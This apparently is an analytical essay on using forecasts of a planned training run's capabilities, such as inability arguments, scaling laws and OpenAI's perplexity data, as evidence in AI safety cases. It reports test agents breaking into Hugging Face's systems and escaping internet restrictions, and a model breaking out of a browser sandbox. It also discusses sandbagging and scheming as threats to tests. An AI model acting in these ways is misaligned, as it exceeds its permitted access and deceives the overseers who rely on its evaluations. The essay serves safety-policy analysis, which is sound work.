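# Forecasting a training run's capabilities before it starts as evidence in a safety case

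## What a safety case asks of a training run that has not begun

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity or system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants or build aircraft write them, and in 2026 leading AI developers began to discuss writing them for training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. If a run needs approval before it begins, the developer has to make its case about a model that does not exist yet. It might argue that the model will be too weak to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can test the model yet, so the evidence has to be a forecast based on formulas fitted to past runs, small-scale runs and trends in what models can do.

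### How a training run produces a model

A frontier training run is one meant to match or beat the most capable models in existence. The first of its two main stages is pretraining, in which the developer feeds vast amounts of text to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The text is cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the network's average error on these predictions, so lower is better. Developers also report it as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 (in natural-logarithm units) is a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

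Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but is not much use as an assistant or an agent. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as proving a theorem, fixing a program or finding something out with a web browser. A grader, usually another program, scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely. This stage differs from pretraining in a way that matters for safety, because the model no longer only predicts text but acts, often by running code and using tools inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

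One base model can go through reinforcement learning several times. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It then said it hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. "A training run" can therefore mean training a new model from scratch or training an existing one further, and anyone who approves runs has to say which they mean.

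Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out and apply the correction. A network with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning requires additional compute because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them.

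Compute appeals to regulators because a developer knows it, at least roughly, before the run starts. Anthropic used a compute threshold in the regulatory framework it published in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants to eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability, since it expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall. That is sensible, but it would remove the only quantity in the scheme that a developer can look up in its own plans.

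Capability is harder to measure precisely. The standard tool is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs, with a rule for scoring them, such as the share the model gets right. The score measures whether the model can do those particular tasks, while the loss measures how well it predicts text in general. The developer needs a model to run before it can measure either one.

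### What a safety case is, and where the practice comes from

Safety cases come from industries in which a single failure can kill many people. British law has required offshore oil and gas operators to produce them since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice through aerospace, nuclear power and car-making to the published policies of AI developers.

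A safety case starts with a main claim, for instance that a fire on the drilling deck will not kill anyone in the living quarters. The next level down lists the claims that would make it true (the wall between them resists fire for two hours, and everyone can leave within one), and the level below that gives the evidence, such as furnace tests and timed drills. A reviewer, the person or body that decides whether the case is good enough, can then work down the levels and look for the weakest support. The case applies only to the setting it describes. If the operator doubles the number of people in the living quarters, the timed drills provide little evidence that everyone can leave in time, and the case needs redoing.

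Sources differ on whether all this applies to training. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training as part of development. But it focuses mainly on deployment, when a finished model is available to study.

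British nuclear operators write a safety case before construction, when there is no reactor to test. They can rely on settled physics, tested components, and often years of experience with reactors of a similar design. AI developers lack much of that support. They have earlier models to learn from, but no theory for predicting from the plan for a run what the resulting model will be able to do.

### Approval before training and approval before release

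Many plans for government oversight of AI concern finished models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed that developers show their models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Under either plan, examiners can give the finished model dangerous tasks and watch what it does.

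Approval before training gives up that evidence, but there is still reason to want it because harm can occur before release. A developer's staff use new models for their own work, including work on the next model, months before customers see them. Once the parameters exist, someone can steal them. During reinforcement learning, a model is already acting on computers that may be less isolated than its developer believes.

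That last worry has already come true. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, after which OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The September escape did little damage, but the barrier had failed, and a release test would have come too late to catch either incident. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

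OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines on an isolated cluster, and has its strongest models try to break out. This is good practice, but a barrier that stops today's best models is evidence about the next model only if the next model is not much better at getting through barriers. So a developer making a safety case before training needs some view of how capable the new model will be, even if the case rests entirely on safeguards.

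### What the developers have proposed

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, is the clearest statement that training itself needs a safety case. The company wants structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", and would like it to meet the standard of a safety case. It acknowledges that this is still an aspiration, and doubts that it can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

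If each level of capability brings behaviour that the level below gave little sign of, then evidence from existing models transfers badly to the next one, and before a run there is no other evidence. OpenAI gives this as a reason why safety cases in general are hard to make rigorous. The problem is most serious for a case that depends on predicting the model.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only the reinforcement-learning stage and exclude both internal and external deployment. They therefore also exclude pretraining. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the developer has a base model it can benchmark, so OpenAI's documentation doesn't need to cover the case where there is no model to measure.

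thezvi's list consists mostly of safeguards: reviews of the training data, tests of alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend), containment, monitoring, written dissents, and sign-off by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. None of the items is a forecast of what the model will be able to do. He thinks that adopting the full list would put the industry far ahead of where it is now, but that it would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that listing known risks with a countermeasure for each doesn't protect against a risk nobody thought to list.

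Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its November post that it had introduced safety cases as a process, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company went further on 30 November and proposed that developers across the industry show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and perplexity would be one of the shared measures. But perplexity measures only text prediction, so a limit expressed in it would need some account of which abilities appear at which perplexity.

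On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He starts from the view that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The fullest summary of his five principles is in Spanish, in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Frontier companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Except for safety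 work, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop successors.

Under the remaining principle, Amodei would rather block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap compute. He leaves it to a qualified agency to set the thresholds. Applying them to deployment is straightforward in principle, because the agency can test the model. But before a training run starts, nobody can observe whether the model will pass a threshold, so a regulator who wants to stop the run at that point has to act on a prediction. Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for the thresholds, but how anyone would make the prediction seems to me the larger gap.

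Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants training to stop by default. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It also reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Both companies have nevertheless slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

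### A halt with approval run by run

One proposal, which falls between Amodei's outline and a permanent ban, is to halt frontier training and require separate approval for each new run. The developer would describe the compute, the data, the reinforcement learning to follow and its planned internal uses of the model, and submit a safety case for the run. A reviewer would accept or reject the safety case, and approval would not carry over to a larger run. This is stricter than Amodei's outline because the developer would need grounds to start a run, whereas his regulator would need grounds to stop one.

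Under such a regime, a developer could argue that its safeguards would hold even if the model turned out to be dangerous. That would be hard to show, given the record of 2026. The developer could instead make an inability argument, that the model will not be capable enough to cause the harm in question even if it or its users tried. Tests can support this argument for a model that exists, but for a planned model the developer has only its forecast. The question is whether a forecast can support the claim that the next model will be too weak to be dangerous.

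## The inability argument for a model that does not exist yet

Developers already make inability arguments about models they have built, usually without calling them that. When a company reports that a model failed tests for dangerous skills, and releases the model partly for that reason, it is arguing that the model is too weak to do serious harm.

### The argument for a model that exists

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of the argument. It compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, because this robber doesn't steal, or because the robber is an infant and can't. The inability argument corresponds to the last case, and it has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the developer has published the model's parameters and lifted every restriction on its use.

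A red team (people who look for ways to attack or misuse a system) first lists the strategies by which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm. Trying most of these strategies would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the harmful activity either. For example, a model might survive on the internet by earning money and copying itself, and a proxy task for this strategy is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on human demonstrations of the tasks and shows that it still fails them. The argument also needs three other claims: fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, the model will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it, and the red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as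 the users and models it represents.

Fine-tuning matters so much here because a success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure has several possible explanations. The model might be unable to do the task, it might have been prompted poorly, or it might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training on demonstrations makes the last two explanations less likely, but Clymer and colleagues admit that nobody has a good understanding of when this works. For example, the model might be able to do the task using a method that the demonstrations don't show.

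*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the inability argument to cyberattacks. In its main example, someone with technical skills but no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. Testers first measure how well people at different skill levels do using only internet search. The inability claim holds if the non-expert, helped by the model, still scores below a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. Goemans and colleagues test only the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that attacks that are harder for people are also harder for the model.

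They also list "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. Testers under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly on. A government might have a private database of software flaws and fine-tune the model better than the testers could. Their main remedy for the second problem is to set the threshold low enough that a moderate improvement wouldn't matter. They have no proxy tasks for attacks unlike any seen before, and they rely on monitoring after release, which comes too late to inform the decision whether to train the model.

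Google DeepMind has published an inability argument for an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to do severe harm while hiding its aims. It then uses proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. A developer could use the same structure for a planned run and would then need a correct forecast for only one of the two abilities. This would help little if both abilities tend to improve together.

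*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the idea more loosely. Its example is the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", supported by training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. But a model that refuses may still be able to help, and people who can modify it may be able to undo the refusals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets its danger thresholds, therefore calls for testing a version of each model that rarely refuses. An inability argument for a planned run should likewise not rely on refusals.

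### Six premises for a planned run

Clymer and colleagues and Goemans and colleagues were writing mainly about deployment, though both groups thought safety cases could also inform decisions about training. Adapting the argument takes more than a change of tense, because its central steps describe experiments on the model. For a planned run, the argument looks like this:

1. A model below the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance, cannot cause the harm in question, even if it or its users try.
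2. The proxy tasks track that threshold, so a model that fails them is below it.
3. The planned run will produce a model below the threshold, as those tasks measure it.
4. The forecasting method works at the scale of the planned run.
5. Post-training, better tools and other later improvements will not lift the model over the threshold.
6. The developer will carry out the run that it forecast.

Premise 3, the forecast, replaces the tests. The premises about the method and the plan give the developer reasons to believe it.

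A model that caused the harm while still below the threshold would refute the first premise, and the record of 2026 includes a partial example. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the first model the company has placed at Critical and says that Astra had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so agents below Critical broke into a real company. The break-in fell far short of what OpenAI means by severe harm, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Critical may still be the right threshold for harm on that scale. A reviewer worried about the smaller harms that Anthropic's draft bill covers would probably want a lower threshold.

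The premise about proxy tasks is false if some model fails them but can still do the real task they stand in for. Before the run, a developer can look for such a model by giving existing models that fail the proxy tasks more realistic exercises. Perplexity, which OpenAI wants to use as a shared measure, looks weak as a proxy. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ a lot in their ability to attack a computer network.

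Benchmarks have a different weakness, contamination, which usually means that test material has entered the training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error when a developer relies on a single test. A forecast can be too high or too low, because contamination distorts the trend that the developer is extrapolating.

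A forecast that the model will stay below the threshold is easy to refute by testing the finished model, but by then the model may already have spent weeks running code in a sandbox. Testing checkpoints, the copies saved partway through training, would give earlier warning. Before the run starts, a reviewer has to judge the forecast by its method.

The usual way to judge a forecasting method is to back-test it. The developer fits the method to smaller past runs and uses it to predict a larger one whose result is known but withheld. If the true result falls outside the predicted range, the method has failed at that extrapolation ratio, which is the compute of the larger run divided by that of the largest run used in the fit. A method that has worked for tenfold jumps has no record on hundredfold ones. OpenAI already does smaller runs before large ones for other reasons. Help Net Security reported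 that while OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold in August, the company did smaller-scale training to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Runs like these could also supply data for a capability forecast.

The premise that the finished model will stay below the threshold is false if anyone later gets it over with a better prompt, a new tool or some fine-tuning. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people will eventually get from it. The premise can't reasonably cover an unlimited period, so the approval needs an end date, after which the developer has to argue the case again. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could instead keep testing a model after release and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, but this works only as long as nobody steals the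 parameters.

A reviewer can refute the last premise from training logs alone. A developer that extends the run, changes the data or adds new kinds of reinforcement-learning task is no longer carrying out the run it forecast. The forecast is then void, even if the developer had a good reason for the change, such as finding a better algorithm halfway through. The reviewer can see the change in time to stop the run.

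Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four premises about the threshold, the proxy tasks, the forecast and later improvements. Suppose also that the figure for the forecast already includes any doubts about the method and the plan. If the four premises are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 81%. The other 19% is the chance that at least one premise fails and the argument gives no assurance. It is not the chance of a catastrophe, since a premise can fail without anything bad happening.

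### Why a best guess is not enough

Most forecasts are best guesses at the most likely result. That suits a developer budgeting for a run, who might reasonably treat overestimates and underestimates alike. In an inability argument, only underestimates of the model's capabilities matter. If the median forecast is just under the threshold, the model has nearly an even chance of crossing it.

The developer therefore needs an upper bound, a level that the model will exceed only with some small, stated probability. Suppose the threshold is 50 out of 100 on the proxy tasks and the forecast is 40. If the method's past forecasts were at least ten points too low one time in six, that record suggests a roughly one in six chance that the model will reach the threshold. The developer has to derive the upper bound from this record of errors, and the reviewer decides how small the probability of exceeding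 it should be.

OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. A developer whose best guess fell slightly short of Critical could read that as requiring no extra safeguards. A safety case would instead put the burden on the developer to show that the model won't reach Critical, and the developer would fail to meet it if it didn't know either way.

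An inability argument for Astra would have failed 25 days before anyone established that the model had reached the Critical threshold, even though OpenAI could test the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that it had.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach a threshold, because small doubts about the tests, the threshold or sandbagging start to matter. A forecast adds another source of error, so a developer relying on one should abandon the inability argument at a lower expected score than a developer with a finished model.

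### Absolute and marginal inability

A developer might claim that a planned model will be below the threshold (absolute inability), or that it will be at most a stated amount more capable than a model the reviewer has already approved (a marginal claim).

Suppose an approved model solves 30 of 100 exploit-writing tasks and the threshold is 50. The developer forecasts that its next model will solve 38, with an upper bound of 46. The absolute claim holds because the upper bound is below the threshold. If the reviewer allows a gain of at most ten tasks, the marginal claim fails because the upper bound permits a gain of 16. Now suppose the approved model solves 60, and the reviewer accepted it on the strength of its safeguards. The developer forecasts that the next model will solve 63, with an upper bound of 68. The absolute claim fails, but the marginal claim holds because the upper bound permits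 a gain of only eight.

Marginal claims usually require a shorter extrapolation, and some errors cancel. If the tasks understate both models' capabilities by about the same amount, the measured difference between them is still about right. But a marginal claim supports a weaker conclusion, that the run adds little to a risk somebody has already accepted. If that risk was accepted because of safeguards, the claim also depends on safeguards built for a model that solves 60 tasks still working on one that may solve 68. Even a small gain in score could be enough for the model to get past them.

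Small gains also add up. A developer that goes from 30 tasks to 38 and then keeps adding eight per run will cross the threshold of 50 on its third run, though no single run looks alarming. The obvious fix is to measure every gain from one fixed reference model. OpenAI already uses fixed baselines for its thresholds in two areas. It judges how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021, and how much a model speeds up AI research, compared with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024.

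The framework also has a clause on "marginal risk", but it makes a different comparison. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it publicly acknowledges the change, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remains more protective than the other developer. A reviewer approving training runs one by one shouldn't accept a rival's unapproved model as the reference for a marginal claim, because the least careful developer would then set the baseline for everyone.

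### Can anyone set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities and that nobody can reliably forecast future models' capabilities. If they are right, the inability argument for a planned run fails for both reasons.

Barnett and Thiergart's best evidence that tests can understate a model's abilities comes from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. On a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. The Naptime project then gave the model better scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Without any retraining, the model exploited 71% of the bugs at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart conclude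 that failing a test is weak evidence of inability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. The same problem affects forecasts for a planned run. A forecast fitted to past test results predicts what testers will draw out of the next model, which may be much less than the model can do.

They criticize the common forecasting practice of watching for precursors, weaker skills that are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones. A dangerous skill might follow its precursor so quickly that it appears before the next round of tests. The two might also appear together if a third factor drives both, and a research breakthrough could change the order in which skills appear.

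The best reply accepts that no test can establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities with certainty. A safety case only has to show that the probability of harm is low enough, which isn't hard for a weak enough model. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a model from 2019, which they think is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They say developers should show a large margin of safety, because scaffolding keeps improving, and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can only manage the easier versions is probably far from managing the real task. Forecasts don't have to rely on these easier tasks, either. If a method has repeatedly predicted what the best testers could get larger models to do, that record is evidence for its next prediction, even if nobody can explain why the method works.

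Barnett and Thiergart concede that, to assess misuse, testers need to consider only what humans can get out of the model, and that testers who can fine-tune an unrestricted version may get more out of it than attackers who can't. They also think it may become easier to draw out the abilities of future models, which might depend less on scaffolding, though they call this very uncertain.

The reply seems right for misuse and for runs well below the frontier. It is weakest for a model that might do harm on its own before release, which is where approval before training matters most. Such a model might use abilities that no tester found, so having better testers than the attackers doesn't help. The developer would need a margin wide enough to cover what its testers missed, and the jump from 5% to 71% suggests that this margin could take up most of the scale.

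### Domains in which inability is already lost

A run that aims beyond today's frontier has no such margin in some domains. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

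Anthropic is in a similar position with chemical and biological weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached its CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Clymer and colleagues expected something like this in 2024, when they rated inability arguments as weak for very capable systems because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities.

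Developers therefore have to argue inability separately for each domain, with its own threshold, proxy tasks and forecast. The developer of a more capable successor to Opus 5.5 could not claim absolute inability at CB-1, but could still try to show that the model will fall short of CB-2. The developer of a more capable successor to Astra can't claim absolute inability at the Critical threshold in hacking, so it would have to make a marginal claim or argue from safeguards. Developers that are further behind may still be able to claim inability in every domain, but one that plans a run on Astra's scale should have to explain why its model won't have Astra's abilities.

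An inability claim in one domain can also depend on the model's capabilities in another. OpenAI's framework warns that a model able to act autonomously for long periods and get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. For instance, an inability claim about biological weapons may assume that only the developer can fine-tune the model. That assumption is much less reliable if the model can break into the systems that protect its own parameters.

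A safety case that falls back on safeguards still needs a forecast. The AI Security Institute expects arguments from safeguards to usually still rely on some claim of inability. For a more capable successor to Astra, the developer would have to forecast that the model won't be able to break out of its training sandbox, even though Astra has already broken out of a hardened browser's sandbox.

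## Forecasting the loss of a larger model

Loss is probably the easiest thing to predict about a training run before it starts. It falls smoothly as developers add parameters and data, at least while they keep the rest of the method the same. A developer can therefore train a set of small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their losses, and extend it to the planned size. Most other forecasts of capability involve messier quantities, so a reviewer can hope for them to be roughly as accurate as loss forecasts at best.

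### Fitting a scaling law and extending it

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a team at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the developer has to estimate. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a text. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and tokens.

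Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the formula's five constants to the measured losses, using an error measure that keeps a few odd runs from dominating the fit. This gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

To use the formula, a developer enters the number of parameters and training tokens planned for the run. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Adding E gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. If the developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by a factor of the square root of ten, because compute is roughly proportional to their product. With the resulting 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, both figures approximate,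 the two terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss is about 1.86.

Ten times the compute has lowered the loss by only 0.07. The next tenfold increase would lower it by 0.05 and the one after that by 0.04. Under the formula, each tenfold increase shrinks only the part of the loss above E, by a little under 30%. A forecast therefore has to be accurate to a few hundredths to be of any use.

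### How the error grows with distance

Estimating E is the hard part. Over the range of the small runs, a curve with a high floor and a steep fall can look almost the same as one with a lower floor and a gentler fall. The two curves diverge only at larger scales, where the developer has no data yet.

A dispute over Hoffmann and colleagues' constants shows the size of the problem. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered the losses of many of the original runs from a figure in the paper and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They also pointed out that the original uncertainty ranges were implausibly narrow. Ranges that narrow would have required more than 600,000 runs, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The team later traced the trouble to a fitting program that had stopped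 too early.

Putting the same planned runs into both fits gives these losses (with the differences taken before rounding):

| Compute, relative to 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.94 | 1.97 | 0.04 |
| 10× | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.06 |
| 100× | 1.81 | 1.89 | 0.07 |
| 1,000× | 1.78 | 1.86 | 0.09 |

With unlimited compute the gap would reach 0.13, the difference between the two values of E. Even a small difference in predicted loss can mean a large difference in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A developer would need about ten times the compute to reach 1.86 on the original fit, but about a thousand times on the re-fit.

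An inability argument needs an upper bound on capability, so the developer should report the lowest loss consistent with its small runs. One way to find it is to refit the formula many times on random selections of the runs and look at the spread of the predicted losses. This spread captures the uncertainty in the constants but not the possibility that the formula is wrong at larger scales, which only a back-test on larger runs can reveal.

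### The record of loss forecasts

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by extrapolating from models trained with the same method and 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI used a simpler formula, with total compute in place of separate terms for parameters and data, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any results from the run, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

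The forecast succeeded at a very large extrapolation ratio of 10,000, which shows that loss forecasts can work at the scale of a frontier run. But OpenAI had put a lot of effort into making its training behave predictably across scales, so the result may not hold for a developer that hasn't. It is also a single success, published by the company that made the forecast. A reviewer would want to see every loss forecast the developer had made, including those that were wrong.

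Gadre and colleagues (2024) ran a more open test in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They used experiments with 300 times less compute to predict the losses of two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens and one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Both runs were tiny by frontier standards, but the first usefully tested the method on far more data per parameter than is usual.

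Later work has made the practice look less settled. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting: A Survey of Scaling Laws*, reviewed more than 50 papers and found that most omitted details needed to reproduce their fits. They also showed that such details, including the choice of formula and fitting method, can change a study's conclusions. A safety case that reports a predicted loss without the runs used to predict it would have the same fault, and a reviewer should send it back.

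### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

The best public evidence on a frontier developer's losses comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company published on 22 November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity (the loss) of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, again on internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training.

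GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki associates GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation and GPT-4 with productive chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. He links more recent models, which have scored below 0.8, to large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI researchers had been posing for more than a year. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

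These losses are lower than those in the worked example because code is more predictable than ordinary text. If they are in natural-logarithm units, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct next token a geometric-mean probability of about 37%. The corresponding probability is about 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76 and would be about 50% for a model with a loss of 0.69.

Pachocki argues for watching loss because he thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities, which fine-tuning, prompting and reinforcement learning then draw out. Benchmarks become less informative as models improve (GPT-4 had largely saturated those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3), while loss has remained informative throughout. Loss would also measure progress regardless of how much of the research AI systems were doing. This matters to him because he thinks AI could produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as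 it did in mathematics, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. The industry would then set the next limit. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the new range, and how to attack the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses such a model.

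The essay doesn't set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS notes. It also doesn't define the milestone or name anyone to verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

For a scheme of approvals, a limit on loss would have a real advantage over a limit on capability. Developers measure loss throughout training, so a company could stop a run when it reached the limit, even if the forecast had been wrong. A limit on loss also catches better algorithms, which a limit on compute misses. A METR employee writing as Tenobrus, whom thezvi quotes, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, though he isn't sure it is exactly the right measure. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models.)

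### A trend over time is a poor guide

thezvi's reading of the chart contains a warning for forecasters. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, the loss barely moved. It then fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and the next internal model is lower still. Someone who had extended the trend by date at the end of 2025 would have predicted little further progress in pretraining and been badly wrong.

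A scaling law would have done better only if OpenAI had fitted it to runs that used the new methods. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and partly to automation, with AI making meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. The constants in a scaling law apply to a particular training method, and when researchers find a better method, the whole curve shifts down. A forecast based on last year's small runs will then put the loss too high, so the developer has to repeat those runs with the method it plans to use.

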